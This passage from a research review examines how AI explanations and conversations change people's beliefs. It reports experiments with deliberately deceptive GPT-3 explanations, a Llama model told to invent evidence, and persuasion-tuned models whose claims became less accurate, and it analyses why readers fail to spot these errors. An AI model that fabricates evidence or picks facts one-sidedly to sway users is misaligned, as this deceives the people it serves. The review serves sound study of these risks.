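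People who saw only a wrong verdict still rated true headlines slightly above false ones, at 2.61 against 2.39. When the wrong verdict came with reasons, the order reversed, and people rated false headlines at 2.64 and true ones at 2.36.

Another 610 people rated trivia statements. Wrong verdicts moved them even further than they had moved the headline readers, but adding reasons had no significant effect. The trivia results deserve some caution because one example in the earlier version of the paper is mislabeled. The researchers count the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true, so they classify as deceptive an explanation that correctly says the box is bright orange to help people find it after a crash.

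Danry and colleagues also checked whether each explanation was *logically valid*, meaning that the verdict must be true if the explanation is. For example, the Great Wall's length would be an invalid explanation of its visibility, because a wall can be long but too narrow to see. For false headlines, invalidity reduced the effect of a deceptive explanation by 0.35 points, about as much as the explanations had added on the same measure (0.32). For true headlines, it made no clear difference. Readers therefore seem to have discounted invalid arguments for believing a false headline, but not for doubting a true one.

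That result is tentative because it is one of several such comparisons and the statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.02). GPT-3 is also far weaker than current models, which probably leave fewer obvious gaps between the reasons and the conclusion.

Personal traits offered little protection. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly harder to mislead. Trust in AI made people more likely to follow wrong verdicts, but it didn't change how much the added reasons swayed them. People who said they knew more about a topic were, if anything, slightly more susceptible to deceptive reasons for false headlines.

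### Were the deceptive explanations more persuasive?

Danry and colleagues concluded that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones. People changed their ratings of false headlines by an average of 0.39 points after an honest explanation and 0.68 points after a deceptive one. For true headlines, the changes were 0.54 and 0.94. (An appendix table labels this second pair as trivia, but its caption and the number of ratings fit true headlines.) The researchers suggest that deceptive explanations may benefit from the novelty and emotional content that help false news spread.

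A simpler explanation is that the researchers measured the size of the change without adjusting for where people started, and people are usually somewhat better than chance at telling which headlines are true. Suppose a reader rates a true headline at 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. An honest AI that calls it true can raise her rating by only 1 point, while a deceptive AI that calls it false can lower it by 3. If she always moves a quarter of the way towards the AI's verdict, the honest explanation moves her by 0.25 points and the deceptive one by 0.75, even though she gives both the same weight.

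The published averages allow a rough check. Working backwards from the final ratings and the average changes, people must have started at about 2.0 for false headlines and about 3.3 for true ones. The honest and the deceptive explanations lead to almost the same starting points, which suggests that the method is sound. One can then ask how far people moved towards the end of the scale that the verdict pointed to:

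| Explanation | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the headline false | about 40% of the way | about 40% of the way |
| Calls the headline true | about 31% of the way | about 23% of the way |

On this measure, deceptive explanations have no general advantage. People moved further after explanations of why a headline was false than after explanations of why one was true. Honest explanations moved them about as far as deceptive ones in the first case and slightly further in the second. The exact percentages are rough, because the calculation assumes that people moved only towards the verdict and uses averages that hide a lot of variation. But deceptive explanations probably produced larger changes mainly because they contradicted what people already believed.

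This makes the result less alarming in one way, since lies may not be inherently more convincing. But it is still concerning that readers gave the wrong explanations roughly as much weight as the correct ones.

### Measuring whether readers can tell right from wrong

If an explanation makes people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, it's hard to tell whether it helped. Psychologists use *signal detection theory* for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, and it separates two possible causes of this change.

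Suppose a reader judges how right each answer looks and accepts those above some threshold, and that right answers tend to look a little better than wrong ones. Her *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how much better the right answers look on average, and it is one way to measure discrimination. Her *bias*, written c, is where she sets the threshold. An explanation that lowers the threshold makes her accept more answers, both right and wrong. An explanation helps her tell right answers from wrong ones only if it raises d′.

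Both numbers come from the share of right answers she accepts and the share of wrong answers she accepts:

d′ = z(right answers accepted) − z(wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(right answers accepted) + z(wrong answers accepted)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reader who accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1. If she accepts 84% of both, her d′ is 0, however much she trusts the AI. A negative c means she leans towards accepting answers.

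For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted readers who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates. They gave each participant eight problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had answered half correctly and half incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

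Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. For the remaining two groups, another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote post-hoc explanations that were either one-sided, arguing that the answer was right, or two-sided, giving arguments for and against it.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
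|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 55% | 0.57 | −0.42 |

The paper gives the first column, and the others are calculated from it and the share of accepted answers that were right. Using the slightly different percentages in another of the paper's tables changes d′ by at most about 0.06.

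All of these values are low. A reader with a d′ of 0.57 and no bias would judge 61% of answers correctly when half of the answers are right, compared with 50% by guessing.

### Are two-sided explanations the only ones that help?

Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations genuinely improve people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their argument is that this was the only group to accept clearly more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group that saw only the answer. (The summary group did so too, but by small margins.)

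That test mixes sensitivity with bias. Readers of the full trace had slightly higher sensitivity (d′) than readers of two-sided explanations, and both groups had an overall accuracy of 60.4%, but the trace readers had a lower threshold for accepting answers. If they had been as reluctant to accept answers as the answer-only group, they would have accepted about 68% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones, almost exactly the two-sided group's rates. With the same adjustment, readers of one-sided explanations also do reasonably well, accepting about 66% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones.

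Two-sided explanations were distinctive because they raised d′ without making people more willing to accept answers in general. That is an advantage if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. One would also expect this result from the research on explaining and believing, since a reader who has to consider why an answer might be wrong spends some time assuming that it is.

The experiment is too small to settle which kind of explanation is best. Each d′ is based on about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so its margin of error is roughly ±0.35. The true margin is probably wider, because each participant made several judgements. Even the largest difference in the table, between the full trace and the bare answer, could easily be due to chance. The results therefore don't justify replacing the claim that only two-sided explanations help with the claim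 that traces are best.

Palod and colleagues also write that traces and post-hoc explanations increase *false trust*, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their data, however, false trust was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations, 41.9% for traces and 40.9% for two-sided explanations. They attribute the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. The better evidence for their concern is that readers of one-sided explanations accepted 58% of the wrong answers, about five percentage points more than people who saw no explanation.

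The effect of the explanations may have depended on what participants already knew. Among those who said they couldn't solve a problem, 47% of judgements were correct with the answer alone, 51% with a one-sided explanation, and 57–59% with the other kinds of explanation. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, 80% of judgements were correct with the answer alone and only 62% with a two-sided explanation. Few participants said they knew the answer, so this drop could be noise, but a well-written objection may lead some people to abandon a correct view.

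### Explanations that feel helpful

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 83% of the one-sided explanations helpful, but only 56.5% of the full traces. Readers therefore preferred the more plausible account, although the traces were more likely to be faithful because they came from DeepSeek R1, the model that produced the answers. DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations afterward, so they couldn't show how R1 had reached its answers.

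Readers accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful, and only 36% of the time when they didn't. But whether they found a trace helpful was only weakly related to whether the answer was right. Palod and colleagues' figures imply that about 55% of the answers with traces that readers found helpful were right, compared with about 44% of the rest. For one-sided explanations, the figures were about 51% and 47%, so whether readers found an explanation helpful was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right.

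### Following the AI more without being right more often

An explanation of an exam problem can contain steps the reader hadn't thought of, but many decisions don't involve such steps. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) studied decisions in which the reader already has the relevant facts. Its 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. For each case, they saw a short table of facts, such as the student's weekly study time and number of absences, and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67–76% of cases.

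For each task, one group of 40 people saw only the prediction. Three other groups of 40 also saw an explanation of it, written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone made 20 decisions and found out after each one whether it was correct.

The explanations increased people's reliance on the prediction but not their accuracy. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The somewhat persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and the increase tapered off with the extremely persuasive style, perhaps because people noticed the exaggeration. The researchers had expected reliance to keep rising and accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but neither happened. They also found no clear sign that explanations changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

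People can follow a fairly accurate model more often without becoming more accurate if their reliance on its wrong predictions rises enough. If the model is right 70% of the time, an equal rise in reliance on right and wrong predictions should improve accuracy. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, reliance has to rise about 2.3 times as much on wrong predictions as on right ones. Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions had risen at least as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The experiment may also have missed a small benefit, since an equal rise of five percentage points in reliance would improve accuracy by only two points.

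The lack of a clear benefit is unsurprising, since a paragraph saying that a student will probably pass because she studies a lot and rarely misses class only repeats what the table shows. It can make those facts seem more important, but it gives the reader no new way to find out that the prediction is wrong. Marusich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which similarly found that older kinds of explanation, such as lists of the features that mattered most to a model's prediction, often didn't improve people's decisions more than the prediction alone did. Explanations do sometimes help, as they did for people picking mushrooms in one experiment that Marusich and colleagues cite.

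### Flaws that readers notice

Readers who can't check an answer may still notice problems in the reasoning. In an experiment by Park and colleagues, people read sound and flawed pieces of moral reasoning. The signal detection measure d′ shows how well they detected the flaws, allowing for errors they wrongly reported in sound pieces. It was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for omissions. To notice an omission, readers have to think of the missing fact themselves, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. The values for contradictions and invented details are much higher than any in the exam experiment, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

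Readers who reported an error in a flawed piece rated their trust in the system at 2.0 out of 7 on average, while those who missed the error rated it at 3.1, about the same as readers of sound pieces (3.2). This doesn't prove that spotting the error lowered trust, because people who disliked the verdict may have looked harder for mistakes. Readers were most likely to miss a flaw and still strongly agree with the verdict or trust the system when the flaw was an omission. This happened in 27.5% of the pieces with an omission, compared with 13–14.5% of the pieces with other errors.

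A confident tone made people less likely to report errors. Park and colleagues rewrote the same reasoning to sound hedged, with words such as "might" and "possibly", or confident, with words such as "definitely" and "without doubt". Readers reported errors in 50% of the hedged pieces, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system hardly changed, so asking people how much they trust a system would not have revealed the effect.

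Those percentages appear to include the sound pieces, which makes them harder to interpret. A confident tone may have made readers worse at spotting flaws or less willing to report a flaw in any piece. Park and colleagues found the largest effect for omissions, which supports the first interpretation, but a separate d′ for each tone would be more convincing.

The same distinction matters when a model checks the reasoning. Asked a generic question about errors, a model found 31% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound pieces. When the prompt listed the possible kinds of error, it found 79% and wrongly flagged the same share of sound pieces. Asking specifically about omissions raised the detection rate to 90%, but the model then also flagged half of the sound pieces. The list of errors raised d′ from about 0.3 to 1.6. The question about omissions mostly made the model more likely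 to flag any piece, and d′ fell back to about 1.3.

### When reasons inform and when they only raise acceptance

An explanation can improve a reader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (her d′) only if she can see a difference between explanations of right answers and explanations of wrong ones. If both kinds look equally good, an explanation can still lower her threshold for accepting an answer, but it can't raise her d′.

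Readers may be able to spot a wrong answer to an exam problem, because its explanation may include a step that doesn't follow or a calculation that goes nowhere. They have less to check in an explanation of a headline. Few readers will know whether Planned Parenthood is planning a bus tour, so they can only ask whether the tour would make the headline true, and the results on logical validity suggest that they sometimes do. An explanation of a student's predicted grade gives them almost nothing new to check. Arguments against an answer help by giving readers something to compare with the arguments for it, provided the case against is weaker when the answer is right. As Palod and colleagues note, Kim and colleagues found that sources and visible inconsistencies also reduced reliance on wrong answers.

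How much harm a lower threshold does depends on how often the AI is right. If readers of the exam answers had kept the same acceptance rates with an AI that was right 80% of the time, trace readers would have judged about 70% of answers correctly and readers of two-sided explanations about 65%. With an AI that was right only 20% of the time, the two-sided group would have done better, with 56% against 51%. (Simply accepting everything would win in the first case and rejecting everything in the second, but participants would need to know the AI's accuracy to do that.)

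The headline experiment had a similar result. Reasons widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false headlines by 0.22 points when the AI's verdict was right, but narrowed it by 0.50 points when the verdict was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, reasons would help on balance only if the AI was right about 70% of the time or more.

Current assistants answer many everyday questions accurately well over 70% of the time, so when a reader asks a neutral question, being somewhat more willing to accept the answer may do her more good than harm. The same assistants can be wrong far more often on obscure or disputed questions, which are also the ones she is least able to check.

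## Why arguments full of factual claims persuade

In the headline and exam experiments, people read a single explanation. In a conversation, a model can answer each doubt with several new facts and soon present dozens. Researchers call the number of fact-checkable claims in an argument or conversation its *claim density*. It is a total rather than a rate, despite the name, so longer conversations usually score higher. Claim density predicts fairly well how much a model will change people's views, but the reason is still unclear.

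### Counting and checking claims

Suppose a model writes that the Great Wall is breathtaking, that it runs for more than 20,000 kilometres, and that astronauts have photographed parts of it from orbit. The first is an opinion and the other two are checkable, so the claim density is 2.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) counted claims in about 91,000 conversations about British politics. They had GPT-4o list every checkable claim in each of the chatbot's messages, except very obvious statements, with enough context for the claim to stand alone, such as the country and the year. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each of the 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers treated scores above 50 as accurate.

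Two professional fact-checkers did the same work by hand on 198 messages. Their average counts correlated with the model's at 0.87 and their accuracy scores at 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlations between the two fact-checkers were somewhat lower, at 0.78 for counts and 0.67 for accuracy. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the method works on other models.

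The checker scores each claim separately and doesn't account for what the argument leaves out. It would probably score the argument that the Wall is visible from the Moon as fully accurate. The accuracy figures from these studies therefore reflect false statements but not paltering.

### What made models more persuasive

The conversations came from three experiments published in *Science* in December 2025. The researchers report 76,977 participants, but this counts some people more than once, and 42,357 different people took part. Each participant rated one of 707 political statements from 0 to 100, for example that the police should be free to use live facial recognition in public. One of 19 models then tried to persuade the participant to agree, and the participant rated the statement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive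 conversation.

Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people about nine points, compared with six for a 200-word message from the same model.

The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The most persuasive told the model to lead with facts and evidence that the user was unlikely to know. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human canvassers use, appealing to a person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, were less persuasive than that simple instruction.

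The study also tested two kinds of training. In one, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the other, a reward model learned to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
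|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −5 to −28 across four leading models |
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025, against August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Ten times the computing power in training (models with identical later training) | +1.8 | +5.0 |
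| Giving the model information about the user | +0.4 | not reported |

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, less than half the difference between two versions of GPT-4o that are probably the same size. Personalization mattered even less, even though some models received the user's age, party, education and stated reasons for their view.

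Much of this variation was associated with the number of claims. The instruction to use evidence produced the most claims and the most persuasion, and across the eight instructions each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The researchers estimate that claim density accounts for 44% of the differences in persuasion between all the conditions they tested, and for 75% among the models that companies had fully trained themselves.

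### The cost in accuracy

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When told to use evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, instruction and training. These moved people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. A user in one of these conversations therefore got about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, while the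 average user got about 5 accurate claims and 1 inaccurate one.

The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy doesn't always hold. Larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate, and training on successful conversations improved accuracy without making the models less persuasive. A plausible explanation for the losses in accuracy is that a model soon runs out of solid, relevant facts on a narrow question and produces weaker ones if prompted for more. If so, staying accurate should reduce persuasiveness most when the facts are against the model's position. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models told to use only accurate information became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

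It's also unclear whether the false claims made the arguments more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. The model was no more persuasive than when it was given the ordinary instruction to use evidence. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment barely tested whether making up evidence persuades people.

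A more informative supplementary analysis compared conditions by the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with about 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with about 0.01. Inaccurate claims were also associated with less persuasion than accurate ones in the other two experiments, though the difference was not always clear. People may have discounted some of the false claims, or the models that made more false claims may have argued worse in other ways.

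### Against debaters and canvassers

A meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, summarised by Tadepalli (2026) in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found that AI was about as persuasive as humans on average. Newer models in live conversation do much better.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models with increasingly skilled people. Its four experiments produced 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 participants, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Most conversations were about ten British policy questions, which the debaters had chosen as the ones they could argue best. The most persuasive humans won prizes of up to £1,000, and the models were told to use evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

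| Persuader | Preparation | Persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the questions | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Four days' notice, about 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, using a coaching tool | 9.7 |
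| AI models | None | about 12.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. None of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual humans exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the human groups.

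The last experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

The format favored the language models because everyone had to type, nobody could paste in a prepared answer, and the human persuaders couldn't start writing until the other person had replied. None of the persuaders knew the people they were talking to, and a friend or a doctor might be more persuasive.

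Formal debates give a less one-sided result. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a model faced human experts in Oxford-style debates and won 51.2% of the time. Raters generally gave it higher marks for clarity and confidence, but not for evidence or convincingness. Part of the difference may be that these raters judged arguments from both sides, while participants in the chat experiments heard from only one advocate, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

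### Slowing the model down

Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI's messages to roughly the debaters' length and delayed each one by about 92 seconds.

With the limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (plus or minus about 1.7), and the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The 4.1-point lead is slightly larger than the one in the table because the table pools several experiments.

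The changes in participants' ratings fit the claim-density account. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the limited AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned about 12 points less. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell by only about half as much, and they found the limited AI more human.

The experiment shows that the AI's lead depended on writing a lot very quickly. It doesn't show that the claims caused the lead, because the limits changed the number of words, the speed and the number of claims together. In a separate analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is some evidence that the claims mattered. But speed could matter on its own, since a long and immediate reply leaves people less time to think of objections.

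The coached debaters also made far fewer claims than the limited AI they tied with. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6, compared with 12 for the AI. The unlimited AI made 25 more claims than the limited one and moved people 4.2 points further, or about 0.17 points per claim. At that rate, the debaters should have trailed the limited AI by just over a point, which is within the margin of error. The tie is therefore compatible with the claim-density account but gives it little support.

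### How closely persuasion follows the count

Hackenburg and colleagues also plotted the average number of claims in each group of conversations against that group's persuasive effect. The number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups. When they counted only accurate claims, this fell to 75%. The researchers suggest that the number of claims drives persuasion, whether or not the claims are accurate.

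These figures are less precise than they look because they come from only 13 group averages. A rough calculation that treats the groups as independent puts the true value of the first R² between about 0.67 and 0.97, a range that includes 0.75. Averaging also removes most of the differences between individuals, so the number of claims predicts a single person's change of mind much less accurately.

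There is better evidence that people couldn't spot the false claims. After each conversation, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between these ratings and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was only 0.05. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. This is hardly surprising, since 37 claims in a conversation of the median length, 14 minutes, would leave less than half a minute to consider each one.

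In two cases in the 2025 experiments, persuasiveness didn't follow the number of factual claims. In one, picking replies with a reward model added only about 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have made them about a third of a point more persuasive, but the gain was 2.3 points. The reward model must also have selected for something else, perhaps better-chosen claims.

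When instructed to use evidence, Grok-3 made about 24 more claims per conversation than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That should have made it about seven points more persuasive, but the difference was only about 1.4 points. Its share of accurate claims was about 40 percentage points lower. Each additional claim may persuade people less than the last, or people may notice when a large share of the claims are wrong, even if they can't tell which ones.

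### Which models persuade most

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models argued about raising the US minimum wage to $15 an hour and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. In the first experiment, a campaign-style video about the fees raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, while the models raised it by about 20 on average.

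In the second experiment, each model argued against what the participant already believed. Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half used the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments, which was to provide evidence. The table shows the percentage of people the models moved to the other side, after subtracting changes in a control group.

| Model | Overall | Plain instruction | Instruction to use evidence |
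|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Averaged over the two instructions, Claude was the most persuasive model and Grok the least persuasive in both experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the most persuasive model in the comparison with debaters and canvassers. Most differences between the two instructions are small compared with their uncertainty, but GPT's drop with the instruction to use evidence is hard to attribute to chance. An earlier model, GPT-4.1, also did worse with that instruction, moving 12.7% of people instead of 17.1%.

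Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasive strategies. Naming sources and giving numbers had no clear association with how much users were persuaded. Urging users to do something practical, such as phoning their representative, had the strongest association with persuasion, and rebutting them was associated with less persuasion.

That counts against a simple version of the claim-density account, but not decisively. The ratings measured how prominent the evidence was on a five-point scale, not the number of claims. The researchers also warn that a model may change its strategy in response to the user. It might suggest phoning a representative only once the user is persuaded, and present more statistics when the user resists, which would make evidence look less effective than it is.

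In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for the policies by about 26 percentage points among opponents and lowered it by about 12 among supporters. Nobody can say exactly how far either group should have moved, because policy questions have no answer key. But the evidence on the minimum wage was the same for both groups, and it can't favour both sides at once. At least some people must therefore have changed their minds because of which facts the model gave them.

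### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants to rate the policies again, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 did. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero, so the AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating to the charity.

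The researchers hadn't originally planned this follow-up, but the decline is too large for that to explain it. It also fits the 2025 experiments, in which 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Little of a single conversation's effect therefore remains after most of a year. Nobody has yet measured what happens when people discuss politics with the same assistant every week. Even a short-lived effect could matter if the conversation takes place shortly before a vote.

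### Three explanations

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three reasons why arguments with more factual claims might be more persuasive, but their data can't distinguish between them. The difference matters because the reader is making a mistake under some of these explanations but not others.

The simplest explanation is that each claim adds a little weight to the argument. Being persuaded this way can be reasonable, since a reader who learns a new and relevant fact should take it into account. But she makes a mistake if she treats the facts an advocate has selected as though they were a fair sample of the evidence.

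The second explanation is that different claims matter to different people, so a longer list is more likely to include one that matters to a particular reader. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim has a 3% chance of mattering to a given reader. A list of 12 claims would then include at least one that matters for 31% of readers, and a list of 37 would do so for 68%. A reader persuaded this way may have found a reason she had overlooked. But a model arguing for the opposite view would have been just as likely to find a claim that mattered to her.

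The small effect of personalization is weak evidence against this explanation. If people differed greatly in what persuades them, a model that knew a lot about the user should have had a large advantage. But a user's age and party may not reveal which fact about rail funding would change her mind.

The third explanation is that readers assume a case with many claims must be strong, without weighing each claim. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 1984 work by Petty and Cacioppo on how people's involvement in an issue affects their response to the quantity and quality of arguments. Like the tailored proposals on Freelancer.com, a long list of facts is little evidence of quality once a model can write it in seconds. If this explanation is right, most of the confidence readers gain is mistaken.

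Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the number of claims worked mainly as a cue, the AI's effect would probably have faded faster than the humans'. The AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%, but the true human figure could be anywhere from zero to about 25%, so the comparison is weak evidence. The AI's lead was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue. The first and third explanations both predict this, because such people have more to learn and are less able to judge individual claims.

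To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary only the number of claims. They could collect 40 claims about one policy and measure how much each one alone changes people's opinions. They could then show new readers 4, 12 or 36 of these claims, chosen at random, and add neutral text so that every message has the same length and is presented at the same speed.

If each claim persuades readers a little, the effects of the individual claims should roughly add up to the effect of the whole set. If a reader is persuaded only by the claim that matters to her, showing her that claim alone should work about as well as showing her all 36. If readers take the number of claims as a sign of a strong argument, adding claims that persuaded nobody on their own should still make the message more persuasive, until readers learn that the model could have written just as many for the other side.

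## Whether true claims have an advantage

A model can list 40 facts in favour of live facial recognition as quickly as 40 against it, and there is no established correct answer as to which list should be more convincing. Many other claims are true or false, and for those it matters whether the true side is easier to argue. The *truth advantage* is the extent to which arguments for true claims persuade more than arguments for false ones. If it is large, making arguments easier to produce should leave people better informed overall, even if models write equally many for both sides.

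### Two predictions

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and others argue that people are much less gullible than popular accounts suggest. On this view, people exercise *epistemic vigilance* by comparing what they hear with what they already know, considering who is speaking, and giving strong arguments more weight than weak ones. True claims usually have more and better evidence, so once anyone can produce an argument with almost no effort, the quality of the evidence should decide which side persuades people.

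Costello and colleagues contrast this with a second prediction, that an invented statistic should work about as well as a real one. In the middle of a conversation, a reader can judge whether a reason would support the conclusion if it were true, but she usually can't check whether it is true. The invented statistic might even work better, because a liar, unlike an honest advocate, can make up whatever evidence would be most convincing.

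The two predictions differ on what a reader can infer from finding an argument convincing. If vigilance works, good cases for true claims convince her more often than good cases for false ones, so her conviction is some evidence that the claim is true. If it doesn't, both convince her equally often, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her conviction is not evidence either way.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

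Psychologists have often said that facts can't change belief in conspiracy theories because the theories satisfy a need for certainty, security or uniqueness. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that the facts used to challenge these beliefs had been too general. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those particular reasons for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with it about something else.

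In the original analysis, belief on a 0-to-100 scale fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. Belief fell by about six points even among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and two months and found no sign that the belief had returned. The changes in political opinion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments faded much faster.

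Those exact figures are out of date. *Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern in 2026. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 the researchers released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The corrected data still show a reduction of about 20% that persists after two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments.

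Related experiments suggest that the evidence accounts for much of the reduction in belief. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, show that the method works whether or not people know they are talking to a machine. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended it to beliefs with deep religious and ethnic roots. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and found that a tailored conversation reduced their confidence in those claims more than a plain statement that the claim was incorrect. In a meta-analysis summarised in PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, Stasielowicz likewise found that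 checking a theory's dates, timelines and numbers works better than urging people to be sceptical in general.

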